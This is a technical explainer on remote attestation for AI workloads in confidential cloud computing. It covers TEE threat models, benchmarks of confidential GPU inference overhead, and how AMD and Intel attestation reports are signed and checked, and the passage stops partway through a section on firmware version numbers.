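# Remote attestation of AI workloads in confidential cloud computing

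## What attestation is and what it can show

Remote attestation is a procedure for checking, over a network, what a distant computer is running. The computer's processor signs a statement about its own hardware and the software loaded on it, and the other party checks this statement before sending anything valuable. In cloud computing, remote attestation is used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the machine operator's software. The combination is called confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, defines the term as protecting data while a program works on it, using a TEE that is rooted in hardware and "attested".

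### Three parties and one machine

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its patient notes. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, belong to a second company, which spent a great deal on training them and does not give out copies. The model runs on GPUs, the processors used for most large models, owned by a third company, a cloud operator.

The hospital fears that the operator's staff, or an intruder in the operator's systems, will read the notes. The model company's program could also secretly log the notes, which it handles in readable form. The model company fears that the operator or the hospital will copy the weights. The operator wants to sell computing time to both without having to persuade either that its staff are honest, and it does not trust the programs that customers bring. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by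 the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, describes the same three parties and sets the goal that the data owner and the model owner each keep their secret without trusting anyone else. *Tyche* (2025), which presents a research system for isolating cloud software, goes further by treating the program that runs the model as a possible source of leaks, and puts that program in a second enclosure inside the first.

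Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit, but not data in use, meaning data that is being processed. The hospital can keep its notes unreadable to anyone without the key while they are on a disk or crossing the network. To write a summary, though, the processor has to combine numbers derived from the notes with the model's weights, and it needs both in readable form. The operator splits each physical machine into several virtual ones with a program called a hypervisor, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on that machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the provider's access as unrestricted. Cohere's *Security Model*, a vendor's documentation for its own hosted models, acknowledges the same about conventional deployments.

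Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. It also gives no assurance that the machine performed the right operations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares cryptographic methods, changes to the model such as watermarks, and trusted execution environments (TEEs), and concludes that only TEEs are practical for now.

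A TEE closes the gap in hardware. According to ANSSI, the processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the current workload, the program computes on the readable data in isolation from other software, and the processor encrypts the result before it returns to memory. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine this way, including its operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that in AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the hypervisor never holds the keys, and the hardware detects tampering with the virtual machine's memory when that memory is accessed.

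The hospital cannot tell from outside whether a VM is isolated, because a confidential VM and an ordinary one both appear as a network address that responds. The operator could start the right program with the protection switched off, which would let the hypervisor read the notes. It could also run a doctored program that sends the notes out itself, even with the protection switched on. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of trusted computing and AI, that organisations are not uncommonly suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run.

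The Confidential Computing Consortium added the word "attested" to its formal definition of confidential computing because many people in the field had regarded attestation as implicit (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2023). By that definition, a customer who switches to confidential VMs but never checks the evidence is not yet doing confidential computing, according to the Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026).

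### Who does what

The field's vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of roles and the messages that pass between them. It is not tied to a particular message format or processor, so its terms fit products that otherwise have little in common.

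The machine being examined is called the attester. It produces evidence, which is a set of signed claims about itself. The most important claims here are measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length number computed from a file or a region of memory. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same hash, so a 48-byte hash can identify gigabytes of software.

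A hash is informative only when compared with a reference value, the known-good measurement of the expected software. An endorsement is a signed statement, usually from the chip's manufacturer, that the hardware can measure and sign correctly. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, endorsements and a policy, and the relying party acts on the result.

| Role | Task | In the hospital example |
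|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The confidential VM and its GPUs |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The makers of the processor and the GPUs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | Whoever builds the software, for instance the model company |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | A service of the chip maker, the operator or an independent firm, or the hospital's own |
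| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital, before it sends notes; the model company, before it releases the key to its weights |

The example has two relying parties, and each needs its own attestation result. Birkholz and colleagues list both situations among their use cases: a healthcare system that withholds patient records from a machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that releases the key to a machine-learning model only after attestation succeeds. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that combines the two on Intel's confidential VMs. It protects the client's text and the owner's LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. The client and the adapter's owner each open a connection, send a challenge and check the evidence under their own policy. The client sends its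 text and the owner sends the decryption key only after these checks pass. In tests with an altered application or altered boot settings, the checks failed before either party sent its secret.

One organisation can hold several roles. A hospital that runs its own verifier is both verifier and relying party, which is harmless. But if an operator runs the verifier for its own machines, the hospital has to rely on the party it set out to check. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, finds that the trust relationships behind their attestation often differ from what users assume.

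Evidence would be worthless if the software being measured could forge it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore divide the attester into an attesting environment, which measures and signs, and a target environment, which contains the software being measured. The target environment must not be able to access the signing key. For a confidential VM, the processor and its firmware take the measurements at the bottom layer. At higher layers, each component can measure the next before starting it, forming a chain.

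### One attestation, step by step

The sequence below adapts an example from the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis to the hospital, with a verifier that the hospital runs itself.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the confidential VM as a challenge.
2. The VM passes the nonce to the trusted hardware of its processor and requests evidence.
3. The hardware gathers the measurements it took when the VM started, adds details such as firmware versions, and signs all of it together with the nonce. The host's software has no access to the signing key.
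4. The VM returns the signed evidence. The operator's network carries it, but the operator cannot change it without spoiling the signature.
5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the claims with its reference values and policy.
6. The hospital takes the result and decides. If the machine passed, it sends the notes; if not, it keeps them.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the operator could record evidence from an unmodified machine and present it later for one that has been tampered with. However, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed claims may be much older, and start-up measurements usually are. For example, a VM that has been running for three weeks signs a fresh nonce together with a three-week-old hash.

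Deployments can go wrong at step 6, though it looks trivial. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody looks. Something has to depend on the result, such as the release of a decryption key. In the RATS architecture, a relying party treats every machine as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its policy.

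### Signatures, certificates and revocation

The signature check in step 5 uses the same method that protects web browsing. The holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the message has changed at all, the check fails. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. For this, a website provides a certificate, in which a certificate authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. A higher authority certifies that authority's key, and so on up to a root certificate that the browser already holds.

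In attestation, the chip's manufacturer acts as the certificate authority. It certifies its chips' signing keys, either directly or through intermediate keys. The verifier stores the manufacturer's root key as its trust anchor, the one key it accepts without further proof. In RATS terms, such a certificate is an endorsement.

Attestation identifies what a machine runs, but the evidence is equally valid whoever owns the machine. The hospital also wants to know who the machine belongs to. A website's certificate identifies a server's owner, but it would still be valid if the server ran spyware. The manufacturer's certificate establishes neither fact, because it shows only that the signature came from a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the parallel of a company that admits only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop of a certain make.

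Private keys sometimes leak, and ANSSI cites hardware attacks that caused this in confidential computing. The issuer then revokes the key's certificate by publishing a notice that it should no longer be accepted, but signatures made with the key still pass the mathematical check. A verifier therefore has to check for revocations along the whole certificate chain. Otherwise, someone with one stolen key can sign valid-looking evidence for a machine that offers no protection.

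### From the TPM to confidential GPUs

These capabilities arrived one at a time. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small separate chip, can guard keys and sign a record of the software that started a computer, but it relies on other components to supply the measurements and does not protect the data that the software processes. Intel's SGX, in processors from 2015, isolated part of a single program in an enclave and could attest that enclave to a remote party. According to ANSSI, developers had to split their programs in two, memory-intensive work ran slowly, and specialised hardware such as GPUs was not supported. The last two limits made SGX a poor fit for large models, which need a lot of memory and GPUs. Confidential VMs protect an entire virtual machine without modification, so developers no longer had to rewrite their programs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates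 this shift to around 2019 and places AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021; server processors with these features followed in 2021 and 2023. NVIDIA extended the TEE to GPUs with its H100 in 2022, which made the hospital's arrangement practical for large models.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If every check passes, the hospital has good grounds to believe that a genuine chip, with its protections on, started software whose hash matches the reference value. That software may still have a vulnerability. Allen and colleagues allow for this by defining a trusted computer as one that makes a program do what it is told, provided that the program is "correctly constructed". Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the typical example of a bug in the code that parses incoming requests, which could let an attacker run commands inside the TEE, alongside the decrypted notes and weights. Weak passwords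 are as exploitable in a confidential VM as anywhere else. Since measurements mostly describe the state at launch, a later break-in does not change the evidence, as the Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges in its 2026 paper.

Attestation helps once someone has looked for the flaw and found it, because relying parties can then refuse every machine that still runs the vulnerable version. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of the hashed code.

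A hash does not show how good a model is. A model whose weights in memory exactly match the model company's release could still invent a drug allergy. Establishing that match also takes extra work because, as Li and colleagues stress, valid evidence about the platform does not by itself show that the program used the approved model. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A hospital would want these assurances too, but no processor signs them by default. *PAL*M* (2026) treats attesting such properties for generative models as a separate research problem.

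Attestation does not keep the service running. The operator controls the power supply and the hypervisor, so it can stop a confidential VM as easily as any other. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers denial of service outside the scope of current TEEs. A hospital that depends on the summaries needs a contract and a fallback in case the service stops. If the hospital moves to a replacement machine, attestation can show only that it is as genuine as the first.

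## Deciding what to guard against and what protection costs

Chip makers design their TEEs to withstand only certain attackers, and they publish threat models that state which ones are covered. Valid evidence shows a customer that the protections are on, but not that they cover the attacker the customer worries about, so the hospital and the model company should read the threat models before they rent anything.

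### The adversaries

The relevant documents for the hospital's arrangement are Intel's white paper on TDX, AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP and, for the GPUs, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025). In the table, "Included" means that the manufacturer aims to keep data secret and unaltered when that adversary attacks.

| Adversary | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPUs |
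|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant of the same machine | Included | Included | Included |
| A compromised hypervisor | Included | Included | Included |
| A rogue administrator working through software | Included | Included | Included |
| Someone with physical access | Partly: covers some tampering with memory, but not the replay of old contents | Partly: covers memory chips taken away for analysis, but not attacks on memory in use | Partly: covers "basic" physical attacks, but not "sophisticated" ones |
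| The chip maker | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| A state that can compel any of them | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The manufacturers all guard against attackers who work through software. Intel treats the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the start-up firmware, attached devices and the platform's administrator as untrusted. AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor for its older SEV technology, but for SEV-SNP it assumes a malicious one that may be working with other components. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) adds that the cloud provider might misconfigure the platform or start the customer's VM from an altered image. NVIDIA's paper also covers the baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard through which technicians can reach everything in a server. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the controller's access to tenant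 data and lets it read only anonymous health data.

Protection against software attackers has two exceptions. None of the manufacturers promises that the VM will keep running, and customers are largely responsible for guarding against side channels, which are traces such as timing or memory access patterns that let an attacker infer secrets without reading them. AMD's white paper leaves most side channels to careful programming inside the VM. AMD also offers no defence against fingerprinting, where the host works out which program is running, because it considers the data more sensitive than the code. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) likewise says to mitigate side-channel leaks in software inside the TEE. In the hospital's case, that job falls to whoever writes the program that runs the model.

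The documents are hard to compare on physical access. Intel's guidance on threat modelling distinguishes a "simple hardware adversary", who has physical access but usually no expensive equipment or unusual training, from a "skilled" one. All three manufacturers cover roughly the attacks that a simple adversary could carry out. A typical one is the cold-boot attack, in which a thief removes a machine's memory chips and reads what remains in them. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus while the VM is running, on the grounds that they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources.

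Intel's white paper appears to go further, claiming some defence against an attacker who captures, modifies or moves memory contents on the bus, and excluding only replay. But after researchers attacked server memory with an interposer (a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory), Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both put such attacks out of scope. Intel's protection also depends on which mode of TDX is used. The white paper describes a cryptographic check on each piece of memory, but a 2026 Intel document on memory protection lists a second mode with only "logical" integrity.

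Nertney and Mandakolathur state the goal that interposers "on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". The GPU's encryption supports that goal on PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. For DDR, the processor's memory, NVIDIA relies on a protection that Intel and AMD decline to promise.

This matters because the operator owns the building. Confidential computing is meant to stop a rogue administrator who attacks through software, but mostly not one who tampers with the hardware. The hospital wanted to avoid trusting the operator, but it still has to trust the operator's locks, cameras and staff vetting. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an attacker would gain. An attack with an interposer takes skill and undisturbed time at a particular machine. One hospital's notes may not be worth that effort, but the model's weights might be, so the model company has more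 reason than the hospital to ask who can open the server racks.

Customers of these products must trust the manufacturer. With Intel, they trust the processor, the TDX module, the code that loads it and the enclave that signs the quotes. With AMD, they trust the chip and the firmware of its built-in security processor. NVIDIA burns a key into each GPU at manufacture, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. If a manufacturer signed firmware that contained a back door, the firmware would still pass the signature check.

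None of the three threat models includes states, but a state can act through the companies it can compel. If it orders the cloud operator to cooperate, it gains an administrator with physical access to the machines. It could also order the chip maker to sign firmware for it. A European hospital that moves to a European cloud changes which government can give orders to its operator, but its processors and GPUs still come from American companies.

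### How much code to trust

Everything inside the protected environment counts as trusted, even code with bugs. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. According to Intel's security specification for Linux guests, it consists of the Intel platform, the TDX module and all the software inside the guest. The customer can't do much about the first two, but the amount of software in the guest depends on the kind of environment.

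According to *Arca* (2026), a design for confidential containers, the trusted software in a process enclave such as an SGX enclave is the application and a small runtime, while in a confidential VM it is the application and the whole guest operating system. *HyperEnclave* (2022), which provides SGX-style enclaves on processors without SGX, uses the enclave model partly to keep the trusted software small.

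Trusted bases vary widely in size. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), which presents a system with a deliberately small trusted base, counts 40,000 lines of code for one of its applications and 60,000 for another. It puts the Xen hypervisor at 200,000 lines, and any design that includes a full Linux kernel in the millions. The counts leave out microcode and other code that manufacturers do not publish, so they somewhat overstate the advantage of the small designs. SGX in particular relies heavily on microcode.

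Containers are a third option. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and many containers normally share one operating system kernel. A confidential container runs in its own protected environment. *TEEMATE* (2024) notes that developers can build one on SGX or on a confidential VM, and that giving each container its own enclave makes it start more slowly and use more memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the VM version, in which software called Kata Containers runs each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit, in a lightweight VM. The container images are unpacked only inside that VM. The operator can keep its usual tools for scheduling and restarting programs.

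*Arca* lists a larger trusted base and a larger attack surface among the drawbacks of confidential containers, because the guest needs extra software to manage the containers. NVIDIA's design reduces both by stripping the guest operating system to a minimum. A minimal guest that runs one container may well hold less code than an ordinary confidential VM with a full Linux distribution, so the software installed in the guest matters more than whether the system is called a confidential container or a confidential VM.

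The hospital can't use an SGX enclave with its GPU, because NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Its practical options are a confidential VM or a confidential container inside one. Either way, the hospital trusts a kernel, the GPU driver, the server program that feeds requests to the model, and whatever the model company adds, but it can still insist that nothing else is included.

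### What slows down and what does not

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. Its weights stay in the GPU's own memory, which the hardware prevents the host from accessing in confidential mode. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) attribute the GPU's near-normal speed to the hardware restricting access to this memory rather than encrypting each byte the GPU reads from it.

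In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) disagree and describe data in GPU memory as encrypted. NVIDIA's white paper is ambiguous, since it places the encryption engines on the paths into and out of the GPU but also mentions keys for "GPU memories". Yin and Wang's account fits the measured speeds well, but speed alone can't settle the question. The answer also matters for security, because access control stops other software from reading the memory but would not stop someone who tapped the memory chips from reading it.

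Traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU takes a slower route because the processor blocks all devices, including the GPU, from reading the VM's private memory. The driver inside the VM encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the host can also see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Results return by the reverse route.

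This detour limits how much data can cross per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers and found that roughly one processor core at a time did the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads slowed transfers to the GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 60 to 70% of normal bandwidth with a program that opened many separate GPU sessions, called contexts. The two results are compatible because Asad and Grunseid varied the threads within a single context.

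For a model that is already loaded, the fixed cost of each crossing matters more than bandwidth. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step involves many separate commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the cost of a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. In a test with vLLM, a widely used server program for language models, each step needed about 185 commands:

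185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With eight requests in progress, the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51, or about 50%. With more requests, the server produces more tokens per step while the added time stays about the same, so the relative loss shrinks. Programmers can also reduce the slowdown by recording a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph and submitting it all at once. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, doing this for a whole step cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

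The remaining problem is that copying and computation no longer overlap. Server programs normally copy finished tokens out of the GPU while it works on the next ones. In confidential mode, even an asynchronous copy command blocks the program until the transfer is done, and the GPU sits idle in the meantime.

### The B300 study

Yin and Wang work at Phala, a company that hosts confidential AI. Supermicro lent them a server with eight NVIDIA B300s, which are data-centre GPUs from the Blackwell generation. They compared runs with confidential mode on and off, using Intel TDX for the VM.

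With protection on, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Transfers from the VM to the GPU over one context fell from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s. The drop in serving speed depended on the model and the load. A 27-billion-parameter model lost 13% of its throughput (tokens produced per second). Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and need more small transfers, lost 24.7% and 27.6%. With requests capped at about 1.2 per second, a 120-billion-parameter model lost only 1.1%, because little data was crossing between the VM and the GPU.

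When Yin and Wang profiled the 27-billion-parameter model without start-up effects, its loss was 26% instead of 13%. They traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost to small copies into freshly allocated memory, which took 44 times as long as usual. The profile contained 1,138 of these copies, each taking an extra 1.357 milliseconds.

Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling recovered much of the loss, raising throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, against 4,522 in the best normal run. Yin and Wang put the remaining overhead of confidential computing at about 1%, because a normal run with the same setting reached only 4,153. This fairly explains the cause, but a customer who moves from the best normal service to the best confidential one still loses 9% of throughput.

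Model loading showed the largest change. The default loader took 287 seconds to move a 120-billion-parameter model to the GPU. Yin and Wang's redesigned loader, which prepares several contexts beforehand and uses them in parallel, took 8.36 seconds. They call this a 34-fold slowdown from confidential mode, which overstates the effect because both runs were confidential. The weights fill 59 GiB and would transfer in under 6 seconds even at 11.26 GB/s, so most of the 287 seconds came from how the default loader reads and stages the files. Giving that loader eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds. The result is still useful to the hospital because loading time determines how quickly a replacement machine can take over after a failure.

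Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and Yin and Wang had to return the hardware before they could repeat them all, so they base their claims on large effects. A 13% loss is the smallest effect they interpret, and a difference of a few points between two of their models means little. A patch that recovered more of the lost overlap looked promising, but they did not manage to reproduce its B300 result.

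### Why the published figures differ

NVIDIA advertises confidential performance of up to 98% of normal. Its own B300 results for a 397-billion-parameter model show throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, so some of these results fall below 98%. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested the B200, another Blackwell GPU, on a single host. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the older H100 on Google's cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla.

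| Benchmark | GPU | Server software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, default scheduling | 13–27.6%; 1.1% under light load |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang, patched | Under 1% to about 3% when well tuned |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang, as shipped | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not named | 15.0–17.5% |

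Most of the spread comes from software. NVIDIA tested SGLang, another server program, with patches that move the copying of finished tokens off the critical path, which restores the lost overlap. Asad and Grunseid applied similar patches and got similar results. Without the patches, a small model on one B200 lost more than a third of its throughput. The encryption library also matters. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it encrypts faster on recent processors. A hospital that rents a confidential GPU and installs the standard server program should expect losses closer to Yin and Wang's than to NVIDIA's.

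A faster GPU can lose a larger share of its performance to protection. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on the B300 and on a slower Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, and lost about 26% on the B300 and about 10% on the slower card. A faster GPU finishes its own work sooner, but crossings from the VM take about as long, so they make up a larger share of the total time.

Models that need several GPUs can lose further speed because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth for the group operations that models use. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, leaves this traffic unencrypted in its multi-GPU mode. On B300 systems, the operator's software still configures the NVLink connections, and the tenant cannot attest that software. Server software can reduce the slowdown from encryption,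 but not remove it, by splitting the model so that the GPUs exchange less data. Training involves a lot of this exchange, and eight-GPU training took 11 to 13% longer in two configurations and 24% longer in a third that used lower-precision numbers.

The loss is also larger when answers are short. A model processes its whole input before it writes the first token, and when it is split across GPUs, this phase causes most of the encrypted traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's test on eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Summarising patient notes is an unfavourable case because it combines long inputs with short answers. With inputs of 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, one model lost 14.5% when its GPUs shared the work of each layer's attention step, while a different model that avoided this sharing lost 1.9%. Some optimisations were switched off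 in those runs, so the contrast is more informative than the exact values.

Wang and colleagues report H100 throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but they divide by the confidential throughput. Dividing by normal throughput, as the other benchmarks do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. They also found that the average wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%. They did no low-level profiling, so they could not determine which of these causes was responsible.

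Newer hardware may shorten the path data takes between a confidential VM and a GPU. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, let a GPU directly access the VM's protected memory over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. Both the processor and the GPU must support these standards, and neither Blackwell study could use them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native speed for whole racks of the company's next-generation hardware, Vera Rubin, but gives no measurements.

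### From a percentage to a number of GPUs

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction L, each GPU delivers 1 − L of its former output, so the same load needs 1/(1 − L) times as many GPUs. The percentage increase in GPUs is always larger than the percentage loss in throughput.

| Throughput lost | GPUs needed, relative to normal | In place of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1/0.97 ≈ 1.03 | 104 |
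| 13% | 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15 | 115 |
| 26% | 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 | 136 |
| 39% | 1/0.61 ≈ 1.64 | 164 |

At a fixed rental price per GPU, the cost of each summary rises by the same factor. The difference between 104 and 164 GPUs comes mostly from software, so an engineer who can apply the patches may save more than any negotiation over the rental price. However, that engineer will have fewer performance measurements to work with, because confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters to keep them from leaking information.

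As Wang and colleagues calculate it, a gap of 17.7% means the confidential service needs 17.7% more GPUs. They advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point for similar systems and then testing with real traffic, because the confidential service may also reach its limit sooner. The 30-billion-parameter model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, with 0.84 requests completed per second, while in normal mode it kept rising up to about 40 and reached 1.01. Measurements on a lightly loaded machine would therefore underestimate how many GPUs the hospital needs at its busiest hour.

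## Checking the processor's proof

The hospital's verifier starts with binary data from the confidential VM. An AMD attestation report is 1,184 bytes long, and an Intel quote with its certificates is a few kilobytes. Both manufacturers publish the layouts, so the hospital can write its own checking program or choose an existing one. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX machines, leaves the choice of checks to whoever performs them. This is convenient but risky, because a verifier that skips half the checks will still return "valid".

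### AMD's signing key

Every AMD server chip contains a security processor, a small separate core whose firmware writes and signs the report. The firmware normally signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip derives this key from its own secrets and its firmware's security version numbers, which the manufacturer raises when an update fixes a security flaw. The firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones but not newer ones, so a machine with old firmware can't sign as if it had been updated.

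In the certificate chain, the AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies the VCEK. Processor generations have different roots, so a hospital whose operator runs several generations needs a trust anchor for each. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the download service, the Key Distribution System. A request specifies the product, the chip's ID and the version number of each firmware component, and the service generates a matching certificate on demand. If the request omits a component, the service treats its version as zero and returns a certificate for the wrong key, so a valid report fails the signature check. On Google's cloud, the VM keeps a cached copy of the certificate. The operator can safely handle that copy because any change would invalidate AMD's signature on it.

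The same service publishes a revocation list for each product. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. AMD therefore can't use the list to single out one compromised chip, though it can withdraw the intermediate key of a whole product line. To refuse a particular chip, a verifier has to keep its own list of chip IDs.

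Cloud operators may instead use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD computes it from a secret seed that it keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, encrypts it for one particular chip and sends it to the operator, who loads it. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) places these keys under a separate intermediate certificate. A VLEK certificate identifies the cloud provider instead of the chip, which helps a hospital that wants to know whose machine it is connecting to. But the computation uses only the provider's seed and the firmware version, so all of a provider's machines on the same version appear to share one key, and an attacker who extracted it from one chip could sign for the rest. The hospital may be unable to choose the VCEK instead, because the hypervisor can bar a VM from using it.

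### Intel's signing key

Intel's route is longer because it reuses parts built for SGX.

1. The confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain, asks the TDX module for a report on itself. Only software on the same physical machine can check this report.
2. The VM passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that runs on the host, outside the VM. The enclave confirms that the report comes from this machine and signs it with an attestation key. The result is the quote.
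3. A second Intel enclave vouches for the attestation key. It uses the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to sign a statement about the Quoting Enclave that includes a hash of the attestation key.
4. Intel certifies the PCK through one of two intermediate authorities, and its root certificate stands above both.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for confidential AI on processors and GPUs, describes the last step, in which the enclave returns the quote to the VM and the VM forwards it to the relying party. The PCK, much like AMD's VCEK, depends on firmware versions. According to the *DCAP Attestation Framework* documentation from the vendor enclaive, the enclave derives the PCK from hardware keys, and the PCK is unique to the device, its version numbers and the enclave's own version.

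An operator has to register each server with Intel before Intel will issue a PCK certificate for it, and again after replacing a processor and after some firmware updates. The quote usually carries the PCK's certificate chain, so the verifier needs only the root certificate from elsewhere. Docs.rs' *tdx-quote 0.0.5*, an open-source library for checking quotes, includes that root certificate, which is valid until the end of 2049.

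The verifier still needs revocation lists, a table that rates firmware versions, and a description of the genuine Quoting Enclave. These all come from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service and currently expire 30 days after download. Intel's terms forbid production systems from downloading them again for every check, so someone has to run a cache. If the cloud operator runs it, the operator can't alter the files, because Intel has signed them, but it can keep serving outdated copies. The hospital's verifier should therefore check the expiry dates itself.

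### The fields that decide the outcome

| Question | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| What did the host load at launch? | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| What started after that? | No field | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| Can the host debug the VM? | POLICY, bit 19 | TD attributes, lowest eight bits |
| How old is the security firmware? | Four sets of version numbers | TEE_TCB_SVN, plus numbers in the PCK certificate |
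| What did the guest add? | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes |

The launch measurement is a 48-byte hash. On AMD machines, the hypervisor passes the VM's initial memory contents to the security processor, which adds each piece to a running hash before the VM starts. The hypervisor can load anything, but the hash will include it. The measurement covers only what the host loads at this stage, which may be very little. On Google's TDX machines, for example, the launch measurement, called MRTD, covers only the virtual firmware, the first program to run in the VM. A matching MRTD therefore gives no information about the operating system or the program that runs the model.

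Intel's four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) cover the later stages. Software can't set a register directly. It can only extend it, which works like this:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

SHA-384 is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each stage of the start-up records the next one before running it, so a modified kernel is recorded before it gains control and can't erase the record afterwards. The VM also keeps an event log of what it recorded. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register. Editing the log changes the result, so the log needs no signature of its own. Google's start-up software leaves RTMR3 free for the customer's measurements, which can be trusted only as much as the program that makes them.

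Debug mode deliberately lets the host read a VM's memory. AMD's firmware has a command that decrypts this memory for the hypervisor if the debug bit in the VM's policy allows it. Nobody can change the policy while the VM exists, so the verifier needs to check the bit only once. On Intel, the verifier checks eight bits, which should all be zero. Docs.rs' *dcap-qvl 0.4.0*, another checking library, labels them "TD Under Debug".

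### Reading the version numbers

An AMD attestation report contains four sets of version numbers, each covering the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the processor's microcode. The newest generation, Turin, adds a fifth component to each set and arranges the bytes differently.

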